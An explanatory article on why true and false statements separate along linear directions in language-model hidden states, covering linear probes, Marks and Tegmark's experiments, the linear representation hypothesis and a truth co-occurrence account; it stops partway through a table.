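# Why truth appears as a linear direction in language-model hidden states

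## What has been observed, and what needs explaining

A truth direction is a direction in the internal states of a language model along which true and false statements separate. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups reported such directions, including in models trained only to predict text. A weighted sum of the numbers in these states separates true statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" from false ones such as "The city of Hanoi is in Poland", and the same weighted sum often works for statements about quite different subjects. Nobody designed the models to have these directions, and researchers disagree about why they appear.

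### From next-token prediction to a probe

A language model takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining lowers one quantity, the prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over a very large body of text. For example, if the text is "The city of Paris is in France", a model that gives "France" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of about 0.22 at that token, and a model that gives it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. If the text continues with "Spain" instead, giving "France" a high probability increases the loss, because the loss depends on which token followed and not on whether the statement is true.

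Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers (a vector), and each layer computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them. A hidden state is the vector at one token after one layer, and the residual stream is the running sum that passes up the stack. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Paris is the capital of France.", the hidden state at "Paris" cannot depend on "France", but the hidden state at the full stop can depend on the whole sentence, which is why most researchers look for truth at the end of a statement.

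Researchers use a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a hidden state's numbers and compares it with a threshold. Alain and Bengio introduced it for image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). To train a probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model, record each statement's hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and fit the probe's weights to the labels, without changing the model.

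Here is the procedure with invented hidden states of two numbers each.

| Statement | Label | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | (3, 1) | 4 |
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | true | (5, 3) | 4 |
| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | false | (1, 3) | −4 |
| The city of Hanoi is in Poland. | false | (3, 5) | −4 |

Neither number alone separates the true statements from the false ones, because one true and one false statement have 3 as their first number, and one of each has 3 as its second. The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (2, 4). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, −2), the difference-in-means direction. A statement's score is two times its first number minus two times its second, and a threshold of 0 sorts all four statements correctly. A new statement with hidden state (4, 1) would score 6 and be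 classified as true. The difference between Paris and Tokyo, a shift of (2, 2) in this example, does not change the score. Plotted on paper, the threshold is a straight line between the two groups. With 4,096 numbers, the arithmetic is the same and the threshold is a flat boundary in a higher-dimensional space.

Some truth probes are nonlinear. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the hidden states of two models and tested it on topics held out of its training, as *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the probe reached 71% accuracy, compared with 53% for asking the model directly with five examples in the prompt. However, its training statements were all affirmative, and *Truth is Universal* (Bürger and colleagues, 2024) cites Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that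 it fails on statements containing "not".

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without using labels. The method pairs each question with both "Yes" and "No" and searches for a direction that consistently gives the two versions opposite values, on the reasoning that few features besides truth behave this way.

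### Marks and Tegmark's experiments

The failures on "not" suggested that the early probes might have detected something that only correlates with truth. To check, Marks and Tegmark (2023; final version 2024) used much simpler statements in *The Geometry of Truth*. They generated these from fixed templates, so that little varies within a dataset except the names and the truth value, and studied Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

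One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets places cities in countries. Each country appears about as often in false statements as in true ones, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than false. Another dataset translates Spanish words, as in the false statement "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed the ambiguous cases by hand. Two more, of 1,980 statements each, compare numbers using "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". Marks and Tegmark then negated the city and translation statements with "not", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". In the "and" set, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so the whole statement is true half the time. For harder tests, they used three less uniform collections from earlier work, the largest with 31,960 factual claims. They also added a control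 set of likely and unlikely text that contains no factual claims.

Before fitting any probes, *The Geometry of Truth* uses patching to find which hidden states to examine. The first prompt contains two example statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The second replaces "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true. The paper saves all the hidden states from the Toronto prompt, then reruns the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing one hidden state with its Toronto counterpart and letting the later layers compute from the new value. After each swap, it measures the log-probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If a swap raises this difference, the answer depends on that hidden state.

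In Llama-2-13B, such hidden states occur in three places. Those over the city name presumably encode which city it is. Those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer, since decoding them directly gives words like "true". The third group is over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, before the request for a verdict, and Marks and Tegmark concluded that this group probably encodes the statement's truth value. Llama-2-70B shows the same pattern for cities but not for translations. Patching replaces thousands of numbers at once, so it can show where the relevant hidden states are but not which direction in them matters. Marks and Tegmark tested directions in separate interventions.

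After choosing where to read the hidden states, they plotted the states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The method uses no labels, so it is not fitted to separate true statements from false ones. They gave the model bare statements, with no examples and no question about truth, took the hidden state at each statement's full stop (layer 15 in Llama-2-13B), and plotted each statement along the top two directions. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, the true and false statements of the template datasets form visibly separate groups. In an early version of the paper, which used the original LLaMA-13B, removing the top few components left almost no linearly readable information about truth.

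Truth stands out in these plots partly because the datasets use templates that keep most other things constant. Marks and Tegmark restricted the number comparisons to values between fifty-one and ninety-nine because, with smaller numbers included, the size of the numbers dominated the leading components. In the borrowed set of claims about companies, the plot shows three clusters, one for each sentence template. So the plots do not show that truth is among the most prominent things a model encodes when it reads ordinary text.

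The plots also show that the direction separating true from false statements is only partly shared across datasets. The leading direction for city statements also separates true from false in several other datasets, including the untidy ones. But at layer 12 of Llama-2-13B, city statements and their negations separate along roughly perpendicular directions, and "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate along opposite ones. In that model, the directions for plain and negated city statements are opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and aligned in later layers. Poulis and colleagues found much the same in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their probe for plain city statements reverses the true and false labels on negated ones at layers 4 to 10, but generalizes well to them by the middle layers. For arithmetic, true and false statements separate only in later layers.

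### How well probes transfer

The most informative experiment is to fit a probe on one dataset and test it on another. Marks and Tegmark compared several ways of fitting. Logistic regression, the usual method, adjusts the probe's weights so that its predictions match the labels. If the direction of a second feature is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the probe away from that feature, and therefore away from the truth direction too. The difference in means does not have this problem. In the early version of the paper, probes fitted on statements about cities and their negations together averaged 73% accuracy across the test datasets with logistic regression, 84% with contrast-consistent search and 86% with the difference in means.

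*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares four of the difference-in-means results for Llama-2 with a baseline that doesn't use the model. The baseline is a classifier whose only input is the wording of the statements, represented as short sequences of letters and words. Guessing would score 50% in every case.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording only | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
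| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The most important result is in the top row, where a probe trained only on number comparisons classifies statements about Spanish vocabulary almost without error, even though the two datasets share almost no words. This is hard to explain unless the hidden states for both kinds of statement have something in common.

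The bottom rows are hard to reconcile with a single clean truth direction. A score of 7% is far worse than guessing, and it means that the probe separates the statements very well but with the labels swapped. This happens to the wording baseline because the phrasing that goes with "true" in "ninety-one is larger than fifty-two" goes with "false" once "smaller" replaces "larger". The 13-billion-parameter model's hidden states appear to have the same problem. Marks and Tegmark suspect a second feature, such as how closely two things are associated, that correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other. Fitting on both kinds of statement at once cancels such a feature, which may be why the probes in the top two rows do so well. The larger model is not always better. Llama-2-70B scores 37% on negated cities, about half the smaller model's score.

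### Three things to explain

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, ask why such structure arises during training and how a model computes it. The question of why involves three separate puzzles, and solving one may not solve the others.

Why does a model encode truth at all? To predict the word after "The city of Paris is in", a model needs to have stored that Paris is in France. But once the sentence already names a country, the model does not obviously need to check whether it is the right one.

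The linearity needs explaining because a model could encode truth in other ways. For example, if true statements formed a small disc of points and false ones formed a ring around it, a curved boundary would separate them perfectly but no straight line would, so every linear probe would fail. Real hidden states do not seem to have this arrangement. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared types of probe on several models, and linear probes fitted by logistic regression and a similar method outperformed a small neural network, which could have learned a curved boundary.

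Why different topics share a direction also needs explaining. A probe fitted on numbers scores 97% on Spanish words. Linearity alone doesn't account for this, because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. A model could use one direction for geography, another for Spanish and a third for arithmetic, and the probe would then do no better than chance on Spanish words.

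Probing alone cannot solve these puzzles, because a probe can score well without revealing anything about the model. When hidden states have 4,096 numbers and a dataset has only 354 statements (the size of the negated translation set), some weighted sum of those numbers will almost always reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. Probes therefore have to be judged on new statements, and even there, wording alone can produce high accuracy. Garg's wording-only classifier scores 99% on held-out "larger than" statements and 97% on "smaller than", because the number words predict the label. A probe's 99% accuracy on such statements is therefore not evidence about the model. On plain city statements, the same classifier scores 46%, no better than guessing.

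Garg therefore measures how much of the gap between the wording-only score and a perfect score the probe closes:

(probe accuracy − wording-only accuracy) / (1 − wording-only accuracy)

For the transfer from numbers to Spanish, this gives (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.94. The figure is approximate because a better way of predicting truth from the wording might raise the baseline, but only a much higher baseline would change the result substantially. The hidden states carry information that correlates with truth across topics and that the surface wording does not provide.

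A probe's accuracy does not establish which property it has detected, because the probe can rely on any property that matches the researcher's labels. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements, all simple and uncontroversial, cannot separate "true" from "widely believed". A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. Its accuracy also describes only the finished model, and would be the same whether training favoured tracking truth because it was useful or the direction was a by-product of something else. Explaining why the direction formed therefore requires theories of training and experiments that can distinguish between them.

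The proposed theories try to explain different things. One holds that training makes most concepts linear, which would explain the shape of the encoding but nothing specific to truth. Another holds that models represent truth because tracking it helps predict text. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that false statements cluster together in documents, so one false statement makes another more likely. A third theory holds that models track truthful and untruthful speakers. This would also explain why models represent truth, and why they use the same direction across topics, since an unreliable source may be unreliable on many topics at once. A fourth, that the direction emerges with scale and knowledge, mainly addresses this sharing across topics and which models have it. The last holds that several narrower features can look like a single truth direction, so there is less sharing to explain than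 the best transfer scores suggest.

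## The view that training makes most concepts linear

One explanation is that training makes models represent most concepts as directions, so a model that encodes truth at all will probably encode it that way too. The idea is older than today's language models. In 2013, researchers found that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of language model, "king" minus "queen" was roughly equal to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction represented gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces how such observations grew into a general claim about neural networks, which 447 new papers mentioned by name in 2025.

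### Weak and strong versions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode meaningful concepts as directions in hidden-state space. The strong form covers all or nearly all of the features a network uses, and the weak form covers only some. Lee and colleagues point out that a clear exception counts against the strong form, but nothing counts against the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the exception is not one of the features it covers. Explaining truth directions requires a claim between the two, that training generally tends to produce directions, strongly enough to make one likely for truth.

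The best-known exceptions are concepts that models represent as circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems right. To check whether the models use the circle, they moved the hidden state at "Monday" to another day's position on it and set the rest of that state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state did.

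Defenders of the hypothesis reply that a circle is still linear in a looser sense, because it lies in a plane within hidden-state space. Engels and colleagues accept this, and object only to the claim that every feature has one dimension. A linear probe can pick out any single day, since a straight line can separate one of seven points on a circle from the other six. But no single direction can put all seven in their cyclic order. The shape is still under study. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits it with prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", to see where a sentence with two possible days falls in Llama-3.1-8B's hidden-state space.

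The reply does not work for the networks in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), which are small networks of an older design that read a sequence one token at a time and then reproduce it. Those with hidden states of 48 or 64 numbers stored the order of the tokens in the magnitudes of vectors, in nested layers like those of an onion, and any one direction cuts across several layers. Networks with 128 numbers or more learned a separate linear subspace for each position. The exception may therefore be a result of small hidden states, and if so, it would matter little for models with thousands of numbers per hidden state. Even in large models, however, some behaviours fit a single direction badly. Braun (2025) suggests in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that this is why steering those behaviours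 is unreliable.

Truth differs from weekdays and positions because it has only two values in the datasets, and two points always lie on a line. Truth could be nonlinear only if the shift from false to true varied between kinds of statement. Suppose that true plain statements differ from false ones by a vector v, and that true negated statements differ from false ones by −v. Any linear probe that scores true plain statements higher than false ones then scores true negated statements lower, so none works for both. City statements in the early layers of Llama-2-13B come close to this arrangement. In somewhat later layers the two shifts are perpendicular, which is much less of a problem. If v and w are perpendicular, v + w has a positive inner product with both, so a probe along it scores true statements of both kinds higher than their false counterparts. The model therefore has to compute a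 linear representation of truth, and the hypothesis is incomplete without a reason why training would lead it to do so.

A probe may also fail because the researcher chose the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99%. The hidden states represented the board linearly, with each piece encoded relative to the player whose turn it was.

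### How the output step favours directions

The argument for a general tendency starts from the last thing a language model does. The model takes the final hidden state h and gives every token a score, the inner product of h with that token's unembedding vector (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results). The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For two tokens A and B with unembedding vectors a and b, the total cancels:

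log (P(A) / P(B)) = h · a − h · b = h · (a − b)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A against B. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers, which is what a linear probe computes.

For example, suppose a prompt gives a statement followed by "That is". Considering only "correct" and "wrong" as the next word, the model gives "correct" a probability of 0.3 after a false statement and 0.9 after a true one. The log-odds are ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, and ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, a difference of about 3.0. The final hidden states of true and false statements must therefore differ by about 3.0 in their inner product with the output vector for "correct" minus the one for "wrong". The states can differ in any other way too, but along this direction every true statement scores about 2.20 and every false one about −0.85, so a threshold of 0 separates them.

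If the hidden states of false statements formed a ring around those of true ones, the output step could not produce these probabilities. The log-odds at the centre of a ring are the average of the log-odds around it, so they cannot be higher at the centre than everywhere on the ring. If an earlier layer encoded truth this way, a later one would have to rearrange the hidden states before the model could make "correct" more likely for true statements and "wrong" more likely for false ones. The output step also makes a shared direction across topics more likely, since statements about Spanish and about arithmetic can both lead to the same two words.

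However, a concept can involve many pairs of words, such as "true" and "false" or "yes" and "no", and the differences between the unembedding vectors within these pairs could point in unrelated directions. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) say that the output words represent a concept linearly if these differences point the same way for all pairs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". They prove that, in this case, the log-odds within each pair equal the inner product of the hidden state with the common direction, times a positive number that depends on the pair. One linear probe therefore works for every pair. They also prove that adding a matching direction in the space of hidden states raises the probability of the concept without affecting concepts that can vary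 independently of it.

This common direction differs from the direction researchers get by fitting a probe. If the French texts in the probe's training set were mostly about men, a probe for French could also detect maleness. The common direction would not, because the words in each pair differ only in language, but researchers looking for truth have no pairs that differ only in truth.

The parallel differences are an assumption in these proofs. Park and colleagues tested it in LLaMA-2 and found parallel differences for a range of concepts, including gender, plurals and translation between languages. However, Lee and colleagues note that the part-whole relation did not show the pattern.

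The angles between different concepts are harder to interpret. Park and colleagues show that applying an invertible linear map to all the unembedding vectors, and a compensating map to all the final hidden states, leaves every probability unchanged. In two dimensions, such a map can take the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The prediction loss stays the same, so it cannot determine the angles. But the map does not change whether a flat boundary can separate true from false. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more generally that there is a family of linear hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

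Park and colleagues propose a way of measuring angles under which independent concepts, such as a word's language and its gender, are perpendicular, and report that this holds in LLaMA-2. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that these perpendicular relationships appear practically everywhere, "even at places they should not". Even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

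### Why training might make the differences parallel

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to derive the parallel differences from the training process in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their simplified model of language, a context settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next token settles all of them. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is about royalty but leaves gender open, which "king" or "queen" then settles. Each token corresponds to exactly one combination of values, so every concept has pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept.

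Their log-odds theorem assumes that the model has learned the same log-odds for the two values of a concept in every context that leaves the concept open. For gender, the equation above then implies that "king" minus "queen" has the same inner product with the hidden state of each such context as "man" minus "woman" does. The two difference vectors can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to all of these hidden states, and they must be parallel if those directions are ignored.

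The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent. In real language, they often are not. For example, a female word is much more likely in a context about nuns than in one about monks. Jiang and colleagues consider the condition too strict for language modelling in general. For dependent concepts, they prove the weaker result that the differences lie in a low-dimensional space, but not necessarily along a line.

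Jiang and colleagues then turn to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers in small steps to lower the loss. Many settings of these numbers can fit the same data, and gradient descent tends to arrive at certain ones even though nothing in the loss favors them. Researchers call this tendency its implicit bias. Suppose that one context settles gender as male and another settles it as female, with everything else open. After the first, "queen" and "woman" should both have zero probability. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps lengthening the difference vectors to bring the probabilities closer to it. Because the same two contexts apply to every pair, each step changes every pair's difference vector by some combination of the same two hidden states. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in the limit, all the difference vectors point in the same direction.

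An example with invented numbers shows why the starting point stops mattering. Suppose that "king" minus "queen" starts at (1, 3) and "man" minus "woman" at (1, −3). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. If training adds (30, 0) to both, they become (31, 3) and (31, −3), and the cosine rises to 0.98.

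The proof covers only one part of the training problem, using a simplified loss and fixed hidden states. A further theorem covers the case where the hidden states are also trained, starting from perpendicular vectors of equal length. The difference between the two contexts' hidden states then ends up pointing in the same direction as the differences between words. This theorem is the most relevant one for probing, because researchers look for truth in hidden states, not in unembedding vectors.

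It is doubtful how much of this applies to truth. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) studied a more realistic case, in which several words can follow the same context and most words never do. If the hidden states are again fixed and the data meet certain conditions, gradient descent makes the log-odds of the words that occur match their frequencies, and the unlimited growth affects only the words that never occur. A true statement makes "wrong" less likely as the next word but does not rule it out, because people often deny true statements. The effect of truth is therefore more like the finite shift of 3.0 than the all-or-nothing case in which Jiang and colleagues prove that the differences become parallel.

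Simulations by Jiang and colleagues suggest that linearity does not depend on the exact conditions of the theorems. They generated random sets of three to seven concepts, with random dependencies between them, and trained a model to predict masked concepts. The average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97 in every case, for both tokens and contexts. Linearity largely survived when they left out some contexts, reduced the number of dimensions or used a different training algorithm. So yes-or-no concepts and ordinary training are enough to produce linearity, but the simulated data contained only such concepts, and real text is much messier.

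The results for LLaMA-2 are weaker. Jiang and colleagues used 150 samples of translated sentences for each of several language pairs, and compared the average difference between their hidden states with the differences for 27 word-level concepts. The French–Spanish difference was more similar to the related translation concepts than to others, as the theory predicts, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension. They also found that differences for the same concept align with one another, while those for different concepts are nearly perpendicular. Only the alignment is good evidence for the theory, because the critics' objection to Park and colleagues also applies to the perpendicularity.

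Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have a given linear property or none do, even though the models may differ internally. When those conditions hold, the linearity of a final hidden state depends mainly on the probabilities a model has learned, and therefore on the text it learned them from, rather than on chance differences between models.

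### Truth in the middle layers

These theorems apply only to the final hidden state, because the model multiplies only that state by the unembedding vectors. But Marks and Tegmark read truth at layer 15 of Llama-2-13B's 40 layers. Lee and colleagues find that linear probes and steering also work best in the middle layers for many other concepts, including sentiment and political perspective, and less well towards the end. Researchers have found nonlinear encodings most often in the last layer. If the output step made concepts linear, we would expect nearly the opposite, and Lee and colleagues list this discrepancy as an open problem.

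The argument might extend to earlier layers. Each layer of a transformer begins by multiplying hidden states by weight matrices, so later layers can extract information with little computation if it is stored as a direction. Lee and colleagues mention an explanation of this kind but call it largely speculative. Layer normalization, which rescales a hidden state to a standard length, is another possible source of linearity.

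Jiang and colleagues' model also includes only concepts that the next token reveals. After the full stop in "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", a language model has to predict the start of another sentence, which is unlikely to be "correct" or "wrong". The next token here reveals whether the statement is true only if true and false statements lead to different continuations.

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, compute directions from differences between hidden states, which removes the need for single-word pairs. Lee and colleagues report that Nguyen and Leng applied the method to truthfulness in three sizes of LLaMA-2. The method makes such directions easier to find but does not explain how they form.

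A more direct test uses relational linearity. A model is relationally linear for a question if a linear function of a text's hidden state gives the answer the model would produce if asked that question about the text. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested this for truth in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, using 9,123 of Marks and Tegmark's statements with Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-2-2B. They first asked each model whether each statement was truthful and recorded its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". They then gave the model each statement without the question and fitted a linear probe on its hidden states to reproduce those probabilities.

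On held-out statements, Valer and colleagues' probes of the middle layers matched the models' preferred answers with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of about 0.9 or more. A control probe trained on shuffled hidden states scored about 0.5. Truth was easiest to read in the middle layers, whereas a sentence's tense and language were already readable in early ones. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "True" and "False" or "Valid" and "Invalid" made little difference for Llama but a substantial one for Gemma, especially in early layers.

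So the hidden state of a bare statement already contains, in linear form, most of what the model needs to judge the statement if a question follows. This fits the idea that the direction holds information the model may need for later text. But both models had been further trained to follow instructions, which includes answering questions, so the result may not hold for models trained only to predict text.

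The probes also reproduce the models' answers, whether or not they are right. Valer and colleagues ran the same test for whether sentences express an opinion or a fact. Llama's answers scored 0.63, slightly worse than always choosing the more common label, yet a linear probe reproduced them with a score of 0.88. A model can therefore have a linear direction for its answers about a concept even if it applies the concept poorly.

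How often a fact appears in the training text may also matter. Lee and colleagues report a finding by Merullo and colleagues (2025) that a linear function can map a model's representation of a subject to the related object for relations whose pairs often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals. This fails for relations whose pairs are rarer, such as companies and their chief executives. The finding is about how a model retrieves a fact, not how it encodes the truth of a finished statement, but it shows that the data affect which relations become linear, even with the same model and training method.

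### What a general tendency cannot explain

Even a very strong tendency towards linearity would not explain why different topics share a truth direction, since a model has room for a separate direction for each topic. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features a model can store and read out linearly can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, because directions do not have to be exactly perpendicular. The output step favours a shared direction if the same words, such as "correct" and "wrong", tend to follow statements on every topic. For bare statements, it favours one only if truth affects the later text in a similar way across topics.

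The theorems are also not specific to truth. They start with a concept that affects which token comes next and derive how a model will encode it. The same reasoning would apply to whether a claim is widely believed, or whether its author is careful. The theorems therefore suggest that if knowing a statement is true helps a model predict what follows, the model will probably encode truth as a direction. Whether it helps depends on whether, in the training text, the words that follow true statements differ predictably from those that follow false ones.

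## The view that tracking truth helps predict text

Ravfogel and colleagues argue that tracking truth helps predict text because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Their example is a text that begins "It's well known that the moon landing was a hoax". A model that represents this claim as false can assign a higher probability to another false claim, such as that the Earth is flat.

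This view would explain why a model represents whether a statement is true even after the statement is complete. Representing "The city of Chicago is in Canada." as false can help the model predict later claims in the document, though it comes too late to help predict "Canada". Training doesn't have to reward truthfulness for this to happen, because tracking truth lowers the model's loss by improving its predictions of false text.

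The hypothesis could also explain why different topics share a direction. If a text that is wrong about the moon landing is often wrong about the shape of the Earth too, a model benefits from tracking falsehood in general. If falsehoods clustered only within topics, a separate direction for each topic would work just as well.

### Texts of four tokens

In real text, whether a claim is true correlates with its style, its topic and how often people repeat it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore define artificial texts in which statements are related only by whether they are true. Each text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. An example is "The capital city of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British", if we treat each phrase as one token.

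Every subject has one correct attribute. For each text, a weighted coin flip comes up "true" with probability ρ, the truth rate. If so, both attributes in the text are correct; otherwise, both are random picks from the full list of attributes. The result of the flip is a latent variable, an unobserved property of a text that affects which words follow. The choice of second subject doesn't depend on the first, so the first subject alone doesn't help predict what comes later.

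A model that has memorized the correct attributes can infer the coin flip from the first pair. If the first attribute is wrong, the text is false, and if it is right, the text is almost certainly true, because a random pick is rarely correct. With a truth rate of 0.8 and 512 attributes, a text whose first attribute is correct has a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/512), or about 0.9995, of being true.

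### How much the model saves

The benefit comes at the fourth token. Let n be the number of attributes. A model that ignores the first pair does best by giving the correct second attribute the probability a = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n, and each wrong one the probability b = (1 − ρ)/n. Its average loss at this token is

−a log a − (n − 1) b log b

A model that tracks truth can do better. In a true text, it gives the correct attribute a probability of 1 and has no loss. In a false text, all n attributes are equally likely, so its loss is log n. Its average loss is therefore (1 − ρ) log n. Since log b = log(1 − ρ) − log n, most of the log n terms cancel when we subtract this from the first loss:

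saving = −a log a − (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n) log(1 − ρ) − ((1 − ρ)/n) log n

As n grows, a approaches ρ, while 1/n and (log n)/n both approach 0. This leaves

saving → −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of the truth rate, a measure of how uncertain the coin flip is. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which equals about 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units used earlier for prediction loss. For a large number of attributes, the savings are:

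| Truth rate | Saving in a true text | Saving in a false text | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.08 bits |

When 99% of texts are true, a model that ignores the first pair can confidently predict the true attribute and almost always be right, so tracking truth lowers the average loss only slightly. But in a false text, this model gives each wrong attribute only a hundredth of the probability it should. About four-fifths of the reduction in loss comes from the 1% of texts that are false.

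The limit is a good approximation even for fairly short lists. With 512 attributes and a truth rate of 0.8, the exact saving is 0.717 bits, compared with 0.722 in the limit. Ravfogel and colleagues also find that a small transformer trained on such texts forms a linear truth direction.

Real falsehoods follow patterns. For example, people who are wrong about the shape of the Earth usually believe that it is flat. A model that predicts a falsehood can therefore raise the probability of a particular wrong answer as well as lower the probability of the right one. The average reduction in log loss from knowing the coin flip still cannot exceed the flip's binary entropy, because the flip contains no more information than that.

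The most important assumption is that if one statement is false, the next is always chosen at random too. In real text, a false statement is much weaker evidence about the next one, and the benefit of tracking truth depends on how strong that evidence is.

### The evidence from MAVEN-FACT

To measure the connection in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that records whether each event mentioned in a document happened. They took the training portion, with 73,939 event mentions in 2,913 documents, and discarded the uncertain judgments, leaving 71,274 mentions labeled "certain-true" or "certain-false".

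Of these mentions, 2.09% are certain-false. If they were scattered at random, two mentions would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or about 0.00044. For pairs from the same document, Ravfogel and colleagues found a rate of 0.0009, about twice as high. The share of certain-false mentions also varies more between documents than chance would produce, with a variance 23% higher. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 9 × 10⁻⁴⁹. This p-value is only approximate because the average document has about half a certain-false mention, but the clustering is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

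However, "certain-false" describes an event rather than the truth of a statement. Li and colleagues apply the underlying label to an event that is "certain not to happen or have happened", and they told annotators to judge from the text alone. In one of their examples, a driver applied the brakes but "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" gets the label because the driver did not stop, although the sentence may be true.

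The label also misses false claims. If a document asserted that NASA staged the moon landing, annotators following these instructions would mark "staged" as certain to have happened, because the document presents it that way. If the document attributed the claim to someone else, they would generally mark it "possible", and Ravfogel and colleagues discarded mentions with that label.

The MAVEN-FACT figures therefore show that events that did not happen cluster in the same documents, not that false assertions do. An article about a failed attack or a cancelled festival will probably mention several things that did not happen. One annotation rule may add to the clustering, because when an event is labelled as not having happened, the rule extends that label to the events that are preconditions for it.

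The documents are also poorly suited to finding clusters of false claims, because they come from Wikipedia, whose editors try to remove such claims. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles, but MAVEN-FACT adds its labels to an earlier dataset, which Wang, Wang and colleagues built from 4,480 Wikipedia documents in *MAVEN* (2020).

If anything, the figures are better evidence that models would benefit from tracking polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated). Polarity differs from truth, as Marks and Tegmark's negated statements illustrate. "The city of Paris is not in Germany" is negated but true.

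### What a weak correlation is worth

If false assertions cluster as strongly as these events, one certain-false mention would raise the probability that another mention in the same document is certain-false from 2.1% overall to 4.3% (0.0009/0.0209). A model that detected the first falsehood should still assign a probability of about 96% to the next claim being true.

On average, one earlier claim saves at most as many bits as the mutual information between its truth value and the later claim's. To compute the mutual information, we divide the observed probability of each combination of truth values by the probability expected if the claims were independent, take the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, multiply it by the observed probability, and add up the results.

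| Pair of mentions | Observed | Expected if independent | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both certain-false | 0.0009 | 0.000437 | 0.00094 |
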